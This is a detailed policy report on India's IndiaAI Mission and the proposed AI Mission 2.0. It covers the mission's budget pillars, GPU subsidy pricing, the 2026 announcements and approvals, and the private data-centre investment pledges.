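# India's planned AI Mission 2.0

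## How the first IndiaAI Mission works

The IndiaAI Mission is India's national programme for artificial intelligence. The Cabinet approved it in March 2024 with ₹10,371.92 crore, about $1.1 billion, over five years. The money goes to computing power for start-ups and researchers, AI models built in India, start-up funding and, in smaller amounts, training, applications, datasets and safety. The largest single part of the mission is a scheme for renting out computer chips. On 30 January 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the government would move to a larger second phase, AI Mission 2.0, within five to six months. The three main views are that the second phase should pay for spreading the use of AI, for building larger Indian models, or for data, skills and safety.

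### Units and exchange rate

Indian budgets count in lakh and crore. A lakh is 100,000 and a crore is 10 million, so ₹10,371.92 crore is ₹103.7 billion. A lakh crore is one trillion. The commas fall in different places too, because after the last three digits Indian writers group in twos. On the mission's own website, IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, the total computing subsidy granted to projects appears as ₹13,25,87,26,517. Elsewhere that would be ₹13,258,726,517, and an Indian newspaper would round it to ₹1,326 crore. (A grant is a promise to a project. It does not mean that the money has left the treasury.)

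The rupee fell to 96.9 to the dollar in May 2026 and was back near 92 by early December, according to Business Today's *The rupee is back near 92 after hitting 96.9 in May* (2026). It closed at 92.97 on 3 December, according to Nagaland Post's *Rupee falls 2 paise to close at 92.97 against US dollar* (2026). Dollar amounts from here on use a flat rate of ₹93 to the dollar, whatever the date of the rupee figure, so they can differ from those in news reports of the time. At that rate, a crore is about $107,500 and a lakh about $1,075.

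### The Cabinet decision and the seven pillars

The Cabinet chose IndiaAI, an "Independent Business Division" of the state-owned Digital India Corporation, to run the mission, according to the prime minister's website, PMIndia. The corporation comes under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). The division is only partly independent of the ministry, since its chief executive, Abhishek Singh, was also an additional secretary there in January 2025.

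The government planned the mission as a partnership with private companies from the start, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2024), released on the day of the decision. It did not publish how the money would be split among the mission's seven "pillars" until nine months later, on 4 December 2024, when the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, answered a question in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. This was the first time the government had given the split, according to Agrawal's *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute* (2024). Prasada gave the upper house, the Rajya Sabha, the same allocations on 20 December, with a line for overheads, as recorded in MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024). The GPUs in the first row are graphics processing units, the chips that developers most often use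 to train and run AI models.

| Pillar | What it is for | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | A pool of 10,000 or more GPUs for start-ups and researchers | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Large Indian AI models, including models for particular sectors | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Money for AI start-ups, from first idea to commercial product | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
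| FutureSkills | University courses, fellowships, and data and AI labs in smaller cities | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development Initiative | AI tools for problems that ministries and states put forward | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | A single site for non-personal datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Tools, checklists and guidelines for responsible AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% |
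| Total | | 10,371.92 | 100% |

Computing, models and start-up finance account for 82% of the budget. Datasets, skills and safety together get just under 11%. Safety alone gets ₹20.46 crore ($2.2 million), a fifth of what the government set aside for overheads.

Some of the pillars have changed since 2024, most clearly the Innovation Centre. The press office first described it as "a leading academic institution" that would keep research talent in India. By early 2025 the ministry was using the pillar to fund outside teams, mostly start-ups, to build models, and offered them grants, computing credits and equity investment. The ministry had picked 12 teams from more than 500 proposals by February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026). These teams also draw on the compute pillar, so the 19% in the table understates what the mission puts into building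 models.

Among the smaller pillars, FutureSkills is meant to support 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates. The Datasets Platform became a website called AIKosh, which held 7,541 datasets and 273 models in February 2026. Safe & Trusted AI began with eight research projects at universities and other organisations, on subjects such as reducing bias in medical AI and making a trained model forget particular data.

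### How the common compute pool works

Private companies own the chips in the common compute pool, although the Cabinet spoke of "building" computing infrastructure. The government vets those companies, holds down their prices, and pays part of the bill for users it approves.

Providers first bid for a place on an approved list. IndiaAI published its tender on 16 August 2024 and received 19 bids by the November deadline. Evaluators invited 13 bidders to present and passed ten, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications, E2E Networks and Yotta Data Services. Officials opened the ten price offers on 22 January 2025. According to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), a provider joins the list for 36 months, with a possible 12-month extension. Unless both sides agree to extend them, the first group's terms will therefore end around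 early 2028, about a year before the five-year mission does.

The lowest bid then fixes the price. Officials call it "L1", and there is a separate L1 for each type of chip, each size of machine and each length of rental. The company that made the bid goes on the list first, and others can join for that chip only if they match the price. In the first round, E2E Networks made the lowest offer for the Nvidia H100 SXM, a chip that developers use to train large models. It bid ₹170 an hour on demand, or ₹130 an hour for a customer who reserved the chip for a year.

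IndiaAI invites new bids every quarter, and these may not exceed the standing price, as Prasada told parliament in MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025). By May 2025 a newcomer, Cyfuture, had cut the price of an on-demand H100 SXM to ₹153, according to Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). The rule suits users while rental prices are falling, but providers can't use a new bid to pass on higher costs.

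Pricing each configuration separately also produces some odd results. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* (2026) lists March 2026 prices of ₹1,020 an hour for four Nvidia H200 chips and ₹1,125 for eight. Eight H100s in the PCIe version cost ₹2,008, while eight in the faster SXM version cost ₹1,224. An applicant who asks for "eight H100s" without specifying the version could pay 64% more than necessary.

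The official discounts deserve some caution. Vaishnaw told the Rajya Sabha in February 2025 that the bids averaged 42% below market prices (MeitY, *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure*, 2025). But the January bid sheets listed a "market price" of ₹480 an hour for one H100 SXM and ₹11,208 for eight, nearly three times as much per chip. E2E's bid came to ₹170 per chip in both cases, yet the ministry recorded a discount of 65% for one chip and 88% for eight.

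Eligibility depends on the type of user. A start-up must have recognition from the government's industry department and experience in AI, and the portal also sets a threshold of ₹50 lakh in annual revenue or ₹100 lakh in funding (about $54,000 or $108,000). Under IndiaAI's published eligibility rules, a researcher qualifies with an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with at least five citations each), 150 total citations, or a paper in a journal of sufficient standing. Small businesses, students and government bodies can also apply, and each group has its own criteria.

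After officials verify them, applicants submit a project proposal with a technical plan, the expected impact and an itemised estimate of the computing needed. Requests under 5,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour) are approved automatically, and larger ones go to the Program Monitoring and Evaluation Committee, according to the questions and answers on IndiaAI's portal. The threshold is low for anyone training a model, since a single eight-GPU server running for 30 days uses 5,760 GPU-hours. The committee takes requests from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes its list on the 10th of the next, so a team that just misses the window can wait about six weeks for an answer. Approval lapses if the team doesn't start work within 30 days.

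Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) identifies delay as the scheme's main drawback. Cheap chips are scarce, so applicants must be vetted, and developers have to wait. The paper favours vouchers that users could spend with any cloud company that met common standards, provided that the resulting models and datasets were open to all. The pool currently has no such condition. Someone would still have to vet applicants for vouchers, but teams could start work without waiting for a particular provider's chips.

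Finally, the user pays the provider, and the mission covers up to 40% of the computing cost. MeitY announced that share in January 2025, and Prasada confirmed it to parliament in March. Teams that the government has chosen to build foundation models, the large general models on which others build applications, receive the chips free, according to *India AI Mission scales up with 16k GPUs, new models* (Das, 2025). In Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, a person with direct knowledge of the scheme also put the subsidy for these teams at 100%, and at 40% for other work such as running finished models.

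### What ₹65 an hour covers

Ministers usually sum up the scheme in one number: GPUs at ₹65 an hour, or about 70 US cents. The press office's February 2026 account attached that price to "more than 38,000 high-end GPUs". In fact ₹65 is an average over every kind of chip in the pool. Vaishnaw made this clear to the Lok Sabha in July 2025, when he put the average at about ₹65 and the price of an H100 at ₹92, according to The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. The second figure also shows that both are prices after subsidy, because ₹153 less 40% is ₹91.80. (At the portal's launch in March 2025 he had quoted ₹67, Upstox reported.)

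The pool includes many modest chips, which lower the average. The Nvidia L4, which IndiaAI recommends for jobs like translation and signature detection, costs about ₹27 an hour after subsidy. The Nvidia B200, the most expensive chip on the list for a user renting only one, costs ₹194.

A start-up that wants 100 H100 SXM chips for 30 days needs 72,000 GPU-hours (100 × 24 × 30). That is more than fourteen times the limit for automatic approval, so the request goes to the committee. At ₹153 an hour, the chips cost ₹1.10 crore ($118,000) before the subsidy. With the maximum subsidy, the state pays ₹44.1 lakh ($47,000) and the start-up pays ₹66.1 lakh ($71,000). A founder who had budgeted for ₹65 an hour would be ₹19.3 lakh short.

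The same order costs very different amounts with other chips, at on-demand prices from March 2026:

| 100 chips for 30 days | List price per chip-hour | Full bill (₹ lakh) | State pays (₹ lakh) | Start-up pays (₹ lakh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L4 | ₹44.86 | 32.3 | 12.9 | 19.4 |
| Nvidia L40S | ₹67.50 | 48.6 | 19.4 | 29.2 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | ₹153.00 | 110.2 | 44.1 | 66.1 |
| Nvidia B200 | ₹323.00 | 232.6 | 93.0 | 139.5 |

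At May 2025 prices, reserving the H100s for the month instead of renting them on demand would cut the rate to ₹134.10 and the start-up's share to ₹57.9 lakh. Storage adds little, since 100 terabytes of fast storage cost ₹1.2 lakh a month before any subsidy at the first round's lowest bid. For a team on the foundation-model terms, the government would pay the full ₹1.10 crore for the chips.

### From 10,000 GPUs to 38,000

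The official count has grown nearly fourfold from the original target:

- 7 March 2024: the Cabinet sets a target of 10,000 or more GPUs.
- 30 January 2025: after the first round of bids, MeitY announces more than 18,000. A week later it gives the exact number on offer as 18,693.
- 30 May 2025: a second round adds 15,916 to an existing 18,417, for a total of 34,333. By July the figure is 34,381, from 14 providers.
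- 25 March 2026: Prasada tells the Lok Sabha that the mission has onboarded 38,231, the news agency IANS (2026) reported.

"Onboarded" means that a provider has offered a chip and IndiaAI has accepted it into the pool, even if the chip is not yet in a data centre. Of the 18,693 on offer in February 2025, providers had installed 14,461. When the portal opened in March, Vaishnaw spoke of 14,000 GPUs with another 4,000 in the pipeline, and later that month Prasada counted 14,517 on offer at the lowest-bid prices. For several weeks, official figures of "18,000" and "14,000" were both correct because officials were counting different things.

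The latest total of 38,231 GPUs appears to include 1,050 of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), a rival type of AI chip. The third round brought in about 3,850 chips, including the TPUs, according to Telecom Live's *Third tender set to add 3,800 GPUs to IndiaAI GPU cluster*. Adding these to the July 2025 figure of 34,381 gives exactly 38,231. However, in February 2026 the press office listed the TPUs as an addition to the 38,000. Excluding the TPUs from the total leaves about 37,200 GPUs.

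Growth then slowed. In February 2026 the ministry was looking to add 25,000 more GPUs, mainly B200s, according to the Takshashila Institution. But in mid-2026 Business Standard still put the pool at "more than 38,000".

If all 38,231 chips ran around the clock, subsidies would use up the compute pillar's ₹4,563 crore in a little over three years, or sooner once the free computing for foundation models is included. An average price of ₹65 an hour after a 40% subsidy implies a full price of about ₹108 and a subsidy of about ₹43, or roughly ₹1,450 crore a year for all the chips. So far, users have taken up far fewer chips.

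## The January 2026 announcement and what followed

On 30 January 2026, Vaishnaw announced a second phase of the mission at a press briefing ahead of the India AI Impact Summit, an international conference that the government was about to host in New Delhi. The first phase was less than two years into its five-year term. He gave a rough date for the second phase but no budget.

### What Vaishnaw said on 30 January

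The PTI report published by Rediff, *India AI Mission 2.0* (2026), quotes Vaishnaw most fully. He promised "some more additions to the common compute stack", meaning the pool of GPUs, "as we more-or-less close the first part of the AI Mission". He then said that in "another 5-6 months we should be going for the AI Mission 2", and that he would ask for ideas on what else to do "on a much larger scale" in the second version.

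Other outlets reported the sentence differently. Athrady (2026), in *Centre to roll out India AI Mission 2.0 with bigger funding*, reports Vaishnaw as saying that the government would conclude the first phase in five to six months, "after which we should move to AI Mission 2.0". PTI's wording has the second phase beginning between the end of June and the end of July 2026, whereas in Athrady's the first phase would end by then and the second would follow at an unstated date. Telecomlive's *India attracts $70 billion investment in AI infra* gives the same timing as PTI but describes the government as still "considering" a second edition. July 2026 is a fair reading of the date, but only as a target, since all three versions use the word "should".

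Athrady also reported that consultations would begin soon and that the second phase would have significantly more funding. Vaishnaw does not seem to have given a figure.

The meaning of "closing" the first phase is unclear, because in July 2026 the five-year mission would still have had more than two and a half years to run. Vaishnaw may have meant that officials would by then have started every part of the programme, or promised most of the money. In either case, the first phase could continue alongside a second.

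At the same briefing, he said that about $70 billion of investment was flowing into AI infrastructure and that the government would extend computing facilities and industry-approved courses to 500 universities. He also said that IT companies had developed more than 200 AI models for particular sectors and planned to launch them at the summit. Those models were not part of the mission's work.

### What he added in February

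Vaishnaw outlined the second phase at the summit on 17 February. He said it would have "a huge focus on research and development, innovation, AI diffusion" and would strengthen the shared computing built in the first phase, according to Bizz Buzz's *AI Mission 2.0 to launch soon; IndiaAI to add 20,000 GPUs* (2026). Diffusion means the spread of AI use through firms, farms, schools and public services. Telecomlive's *Union Minster Ashwini Vaishnaw outlines IndiaAI Mission 2.0* (2026) adds that he wanted AI to work for micro, small and medium enterprises (MSMEs) and took India's public payments system, UPI, as a model for sharing AI tools.

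Funding research means paying for laboratories and long training runs, while funding diffusion means paying for software, training and support for people who will never build a model. The first phase did some of both, with most of the money going to computing and model-building. Vaishnaw's list did not rank the aims or divide any money between them, so it gives some support to each of the three main views about the second phase.

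He also said that the mission would obtain 20,000 more GPUs, and Bizz Buzz reported that the government expected to have them installed within six months. This plan was part of the existing mission and did not depend on the Cabinet approving a second one.

The statements from January and February differ a good deal in how firm they were:

| What Vaishnaw announced | Number given | Deadline given |
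|---|---|---|
| 20,000 more GPUs in the common compute pool | 20,000 | Six months, so mid-August 2026 |
| A move to AI Mission 2.0 | None | Five to six months, so about July 2026 |
| AI facilities and courses for universities | 500 universities | None |
| Consultations on the second phase | None | "Soon" |
| Larger funding for the second phase | None | None |
| More research, innovation and diffusion | None | None |

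The GPU promise was the only firm commitment on the list, because it alone had both a number and a deadline. Apart from the launch of the second phase, the other items were aims. The launch had a date, but Vaishnaw could not guarantee it alone, because a scheme of this size needs approval from the finance ministry and the Cabinet.

### How a large scheme gets approved

A large central government scheme usually goes through three stages. The ministry that wants it writes a proposal and estimates the cost. The Expenditure Finance Committee, a panel under the finance ministry, then examines the proposal and clears an amount. Finally, the Cabinet decides. A minister can announce a scheme at any stage, so it is hard to tell from an announcement how far the scheme has got.

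India's chip-making programme, the India Semiconductor Mission, completed this route in 2026. It supports chip factories, packaging plants and chip designers, and Vaishnaw is also the minister in charge of it. Its second phase, Semicon 2.0, appeared in the Union Budget in February, within days of his statement about AI Mission 2.0. By 1 July the Expenditure Finance Committee had cleared ₹1.25 lakh crore ($13.4 billion) for it, according to unnamed sources in The Pioneer's *Finance Ministry panel clears Rs 1.25 lakh cr outlay for ISM 2.0* (2026). The first phase had ₹76,000 crore.

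The Cabinet approved Semicon 2.0 on 15 July with ₹1,27,500 crore ($13.7 billion), according to Free Press Journal's *Cabinet Approves ₹2.19 Lakh Crore Projects Including Semicon 2.0 And Mobile Scheme*. This was slightly more than the committee had reportedly cleared. The plan's six parts cover chip fabrication, packaging and testing, design, research, skills and supply chains, according to The Pioneer's *Cabinet approves Rs 1.27 lakh crore ISM 2.0* (2026). The government expects it to attract about ₹4 lakh crore ($43 billion) of private investment.

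In early November Vaishnaw announced that companies could apply under three parts of Semicon 2.0, as reported in Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*. The programme took about five and a half months to get from the Budget to Cabinet approval, and nearly four more to open for applications.

On the same day in July, the Cabinet approved a ₹62,500 crore scheme for making mobile phones. The two electronics schemes together total ₹1.9 lakh crore, about 18 times the budget of the first IndiaAI Mission. The government was evidently able to approve large technology programmes in the month AI Mission 2.0 was due.

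### Whether the Cabinet has approved AI Mission 2.0

As of 6 December 2026, more than four months after the target, the Cabinet does not appear to have approved AI Mission 2.0. Indian news coverage up to that date includes no report of an approval, which would be hard to miss. When the Cabinet approved Semicon 2.0, Business Today published *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026) that afternoon, and other outlets carried the news the same day.

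The second phase had no announced budget or published plan, and in October officials were still buying GPUs under the original ₹10,372 crore mission. MeitY may have written a proposal for the second phase, or even sent one to the Expenditure Finance Committee, without telling the public.

Even after a quick approval, users would have to wait for computing. After the Cabinet approved the first phase in March 2024, IndiaAI took five months to publish its tender for GPUs and a year to open the portal where users apply for them. At that pace, a second phase approved in January 2027 would start providing computing in about January 2028, around when the first group of GPU providers is due to leave the pool.

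### The record from June to December 2026

The government made a number of other moves on AI in the second half of the year. Most of them concerned the existing mission or separate policies:

- **June:** The government began work on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control. A US export-control directive had forced the American company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5, then its latest model, according to Kumar, in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*.
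- **11 July:** Vaishnaw assured industry leaders in Hyderabad that India would add computing capacity, which MeitY's press release called "the need of the hour". Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026) gives no number or date for the addition. The industry leaders proposed "data trusts", which would hold Indian datasets for particular sectors at universities, and Vaishnaw said a pilot could start at IIT Hyderabad.
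- **22 July:** Vaishnaw updated Parliament on the existing mission. It had chosen 20 proposals for Indian models and granted 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours to 237 projects, according to ANI's *India Identifies 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).
- **6 August:** The totals for projects and GPU-hours had not changed, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The same update mentioned an order for an AI system with a speed of 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 billion billion calculations a second.
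- **8 October:** Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. He also said the government would draw up a list of companies that could bid for AI projects in central and state departments, according to Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*.
- **6 November:** Along with the opening of Semicon 2.0, Vaishnaw said that officials were finalising a roadmap for an Indian-designed GPU.
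- **6 December:** The consultation paper was late, and MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

The consultation paper is separate from the consultations that Vaishnaw promised in January on what a second spending programme should include. The paper is about how to regulate AI, with sections on safety, skills and preventing harm. The Hyderabad meeting touched on what the programme should include, since industry leaders there asked for more computing and better data, but MeitY did not present the meeting as a consultation on AI Mission 2.0.

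### What became of the 20,000 GPUs

The 20,000 GPUs were due by mid-August 2026 but do not appear to have arrived. In October the government was still taking bids in a new round that would add 10,000 GPUs to the pool, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). It is not clear whether these are the first half of the 20,000 or a smaller replacement.

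The original number was ambitious but conceivable, since the second round of bidding had added nearly 16,000 GPUs in the four months to the end of May 2025. But those chips were onboarded, not necessarily installed, and installing 20,000 in six months is harder. The third round had also brought in only about 3,850 chips, so interest among providers may already have been weakening.

The 1.1-exaflop system from the August update would not close the gap by itself. An AI system's speed depends on the numerical precision of its calculations, and the 1.1-exaflop figure came without a stated precision. At 16-bit precision, which developers commonly use for training, an Nvidia H100 SXM performs about one quadrillion operations a second, so about 1,100 of them would match the system.

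A senior government official suggested that the problem was a lack of customers, telling Business Standard, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The government was therefore likely to encourage providers to sell computing time to customers worldwide at commercial rates, which would keep the providers profitable until Indian demand grew. The providers had asked for this. Low uptake fits poorly with the July statement that more capacity was "the need of the hour", but they could both be true if start-ups want particular chips, such as the newest Nvidia models, while others go unused.

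The October round also shifts the risk of idle chips from providers to the government. So far, providers have earned nothing from the scheme for chips that nobody used. Under the new terms, the government would buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and pass it on to start-ups, researchers and others as they apply. Providers would have a guaranteed income, which should help them attract investors, but the government would have to pay for the GPU time even if nobody used it.

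If the government bought every hour on 10,000 GPUs for five years, it would buy 438 million GPU-hours (10,000 × 24 × 365 × 5). The table uses the hourly prices that officials gave Business Standard. These prices come from earlier rounds, so the new bids may be lower or higher.

| Price used for all 10,000 chips | ₹ per GPU-hour | Five-year cost (₹ crore) | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 57 | 2,497 | $268 million |
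| Average lowest bid over three rounds | 115 | 5,037 | $542 million |
| Nvidia H100 | 140 | 6,132 | $659 million |
| AMD MI300X | 168 | 7,358 | $791 million |

At the average price, the purchase would cost more than the first phase's entire computing budget of ₹4,563 crore, and the mission has already promised projects about ₹1,326 crore in computing subsidies. If every hour were used and users paid the usual 60%, the net cost to the government would fall to about ₹2,015 crore. It would be higher if many of the hours went to the foundation-model teams, who pay nothing.

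Timing is also a problem, because five years of GPU time bought at the end of 2026 would last until late 2031, more than two years after the first phase is due to end. The government may be planning to buy fewer hours than this calculation assumes, or to pay for everything in advance. Otherwise, the October round would commit part of the second phase's budget before the Cabinet had approved that budget.

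### The proposed ₹20,000 crore fund

By late September, the National Frontier AI and Compute Fund had emerged as a possible source of new money. The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026), in an article on Punjab's claim to a share, describes it as a "proposed" central government fund of ₹20,000 crore ($2.15 billion). That would be nearly twice the total budget of the mission's first phase and more than four times that phase's computing budget.

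The fund was still at an early stage. On 28 September K.B.S. Sidhu, a former special chief secretary of Punjab, wrote to Vaishnaw about it. He urged the state to set up its own AI team at once and send project proposals to MeitY while officials were still designing the fund, rather than wait for the central government to set the rules. His advice only makes sense if the rules were still open. The ₹20,000 crore figure is likewise best read as a proposed amount that could change before approval.

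Sidhu also asked for six standards of accountability, including that the government publish quarterly figures on how much of India's existing AI computing capacity was in use and report to Parliament each year. The quarterly figures would be a useful check on the fund, given officials' comments about low uptake. The projects he had in mind for Punjab were mostly about using AI: crop advice for farmers, better water management, and models that work in Punjabi.

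It is unclear how the fund relates to AI Mission 2.0. It could be the computing part of the second phase, a separate scheme alongside it, or a replacement under another name. If it is only one part, the second phase could be several times the size of the first. If it is a replacement, the word "frontier" in its name suggests a greater focus on large models and computing power than in the programme Vaishnaw outlined in February. In any case, the fund would probably need the Cabinet's approval, as did the first mission, which was about half the size.

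## The $70 billion of investment behind the announcement

The $70 billion that Vaishnaw cited at the January briefing is money that companies plan to spend, mostly on data centres. It is separate from the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget of $1.115 billion and about 63 times as large. The proposed ₹20,000 crore computing fund would equal about 3% of the $70 billion.

Not all of the investment is a result of the mission. Athrady quotes Vaishnaw as counting it "since its launch", apparently meaning the mission's launch, but at least one of the big corporate plans is older. In May 2023, ten months before the Cabinet approved the mission, Amazon announced that it would put $12.7 billion into Indian cloud and AI infrastructure by 2030.

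### From "commitments" to "execution" in nine days

Vaishnaw had used the same figure on 21 January at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Chakravorty's *India to See Up To $150 Bn AI Infrastructure Investments in 2026* reports that India had secured investment commitments worth $70 billion. *World looks at India as a key driver of global innovation* (2026), from the state broadcaster's News On AIR, says he called the money "confirmed". By 30 January, Athrady's report described it as "in the execution phase".

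A company can delay or shrink a commitment, whereas execution suggests that it has started ordering equipment or building. Nothing public happened in those nine days to move the investment from commitment to execution. Some of the difference may also come from the reporting. *Upcoming ‘India AI Impact Summit’ receives massive global response* (IANS, 2026) describes the money as "already flowing", while *India sovereign AI model launch at Impact Summit* (Mathew, 2026) still calls it a commitment after the same briefing.

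The official accounts then differed on how much more companies had announced. exchange4media's *India must build AI infrastructure at home* (2026) reports that on 1 February Vaishnaw put investment already begun at nearly $70 billion and total announcements at around $90 billion. Two weeks later, *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau, also described $70 billion as "already underway" but called the $90 billion additional, which would bring the total to $160 billion. The bureau named no companies or projects, so outsiders can't check either total.

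### The Google, Microsoft and Amazon pledges

Three American companies made large pledges in the months before Davos. Google (2025) announced an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, Andhra Pradesh, in October, and Microsoft and Amazon (2025) followed with their own pledges in December.

| Company | Amount | Period | What the company says the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $15 billion | 2026–2030 | A gigawatt-scale data centre campus, power supply and undersea cables |
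| Microsoft | $17.5 billion, on top of an earlier $3 billion | 2026–2029; the earlier sum by the end of 2026 | Cloud and AI infrastructure, training and running its Indian operations |
| Amazon | More than $35 billion | Through 2030 | All its Indian businesses, including logistics and exports |

The three pledges together come to $70.5 billion, which may be where the minister's figure came from, but neither Vaishnaw nor the ministry appears to have confirmed this. Chakravorty lists the pledges just below the $70 billion figure, but as background rather than as the minister's breakdown. The dates also fit badly with "execution", because almost all of this spending was planned for 2026 to 2030.

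If he did add up the three pledges, the total overstates the investment in AI, mainly because of Amazon. In June 2026 Amazon added $13 billion for AI and cloud infrastructure, raising its planned investment in India to $48 billion. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that more than $21 billion of this was for AI and cloud, according to The News' *Amazon to invest additional $13 billion in India cloud, AI* (2026). Without the new $13 billion, about $8 billion of the original $35 billion, or 23%, was for AI and cloud. w.media's *Amazon to increase AI and cloud investments by US$ 13 billion* (2026) confirms that the $21 billion covers 2026 to 2030, the same years as the full pledge.

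The older plan from 2023 gives a somewhat higher figure of $12.7 billion, which Amazon (2025) said in December 2025 it was still on track to spend. Amazon had presumably spent some of that before 2026, which would explain why only about $8 billion remained. Even the full $12.7 billion would be 36% of the $35 billion pledge. Much of the rest is for Amazon's shopping and delivery business. For example, Amazon (2026) counted towards the pledge about $300 million for its delivery network and its workers' safety and wellbeing.

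If Amazon's pledge is counted as $8 billion instead of $35 billion, the three pledges total about $43.5 billion. That figure is still a little high, because Microsoft's share also covers training and running a business with more than 22,000 employees in India.

A later total also includes Amazon spending outside AI and cloud. ANI's *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026), reporting on a study by the brokerage ICICI Securities, puts the three companies' commitments to AI-focused data centres at $80.5 billion. That total includes Google's $15 billion, Microsoft's $17.5 billion and all $48 billion from Amazon. Counting only the AI and cloud part of Amazon's plan reduces it to about $53.5 billion.

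### The tax holiday to 2047

Two days after Vaishnaw's briefing, the Union Budget offered foreign cloud companies an exemption from Indian tax on income they earn by serving customers abroad from data centres in India. The exemption would cover the tax years 2026–27 to 2046–47, according to the press office's paper on the budget.

Sales to customers in India don't qualify. The foreign company must make them through an Indian reseller, which pays tax on its profits as usual. The foreign company must also buy its data centre services from an Indian company, which pays tax too. If the two belong to the same group, the Indian company can declare a profit of 15% on its costs and the tax authorities will accept it without detailed checks. An Indian subsidiary that spends ₹100 crore running a data centre for its foreign parent would pay tax on ₹15 crore.

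The original plan required the government to approve each foreign company and each data centre by name. Parliament enacted the exemption in the Finance Act 2026, and a second bill in August proposed to drop both approvals, according to Prokerala's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026). Nasscom, the IT industry's trade body, had argued that any company that met the law's conditions should get the exemption, and had opposed using it to impose wider requirements on investment, capacity or sourcing. India Briefing's *India’s Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Act 2026 Explained* (2026) shows that the bill had become an Act by 19 August, but it is unclear whether the data centre clause passed unchanged.

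Data centres already had "infrastructure status" and easier land-use rules before the tax holiday, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Unveils 20-Year Tax Break to Woo Global Data Centers* (2026). Many states add their own concessions on land, power and duties.

### From $150 billion to $200 billion

The targets for further investment rose within weeks. At Davos, Vaishnaw said he expected another $50 billion to $80 billion over the next 12 months (News On AIR gives only the lower figure), which would take the total to as much as $150 billion. On 30 January he said the $70 billion could double by the end of the February summit. On 1 February he said the tax holiday would bring in up to $200 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Budget 2026–27*.

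He repeated the $200 billion figure at the summit, but accounts differ on the period. *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment* (Roy, 2026) reports that India hoped for that much data centre investment "over the next few years". *IndiaAI Mission 2.0*, from the exam-coaching company Vajiram and Ravi, gives more than $200 billion over two years and includes venture capital for chips, models and applications. Roy's account is safer to rely on, and it counts the Google, Microsoft and Amazon pledges towards the $200 billion, so the figure is a target for total investment, including money that companies had already promised.

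Investment pledges to India passed the target within the year. At the summit, the Indian conglomerate Adani Group alone committed $100 billion to data centres by 2035, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Big Tech Writes Big Cheques at India AI Impact Summit 2026*. By late October 2026, commitments over the previous year had passed $300 billion, according to *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, a study of India's data centre boom by the American research firm Rhodium Group.

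Construction was much further behind. India had about 1,280 megawatts of cloud data centre capacity in February 2026, according to industry estimates the press office cited. In June, ICICI Securities counted more than 10,500 megawatts at the "land-banking" stage, which generally means developers have secured sites but not started building. Google broke ground in Visakhapatnam in 2026 and describes the project as entering its construction phase. Microsoft expected to open a large new group of data centres in Hyderabad in mid-2026, but it is unclear whether it did. The government does not appear to have published how much of the $70 billion companies have spent.

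Much of this construction should go ahead, since Rhodium Group expects India's operating capacity to at least triple in three years. The obstacles are mostly practical. A typical project can need 30 to 40 approvals, and ICICI Securities warned that a 50-megawatt grid connection, about one-twentieth the size of Google's campus, takes three to five years in some markets.

### Will the data centres widen access?

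Vaishnaw tied the private investment to the mission's aims from the start. In Google's October 2025 announcement, he said the Visakhapatnam hub would "go a long way in meeting the goals of our India AI mission". He made his fullest argument on 1 February, when he said Indian IT companies need AI infrastructure at home to sell AI services to businesses worldwide.

That is a reasonable case for helping a large export industry, but the mission's subsidised computing is for users who would struggle to pay the full price. Google or Microsoft can charge them the market rate, and the tax exemption does not require a discount. The exemption also favours foreign customers, because income from them is free of Indian tax while income from sales within India is not. Google says its campus will meet demand "across India and around the world" but does not say how much of the capacity India will get. The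 economic estimate in its announcement, which Google commissioned, is that American GDP will gain at least $15 billion over five years.

Rhodium Group concludes that the new data centres will mainly serve users abroad. Its main reason is that Indian customers leave much of the country's existing computing capacity idle, even at subsidised rates. Demand from ordinary businesses is also weak. Only 3.5% of Indian firms pay for AI software or subscriptions, compared with 23.1% in the US, according to *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low* (Basu, 2026).

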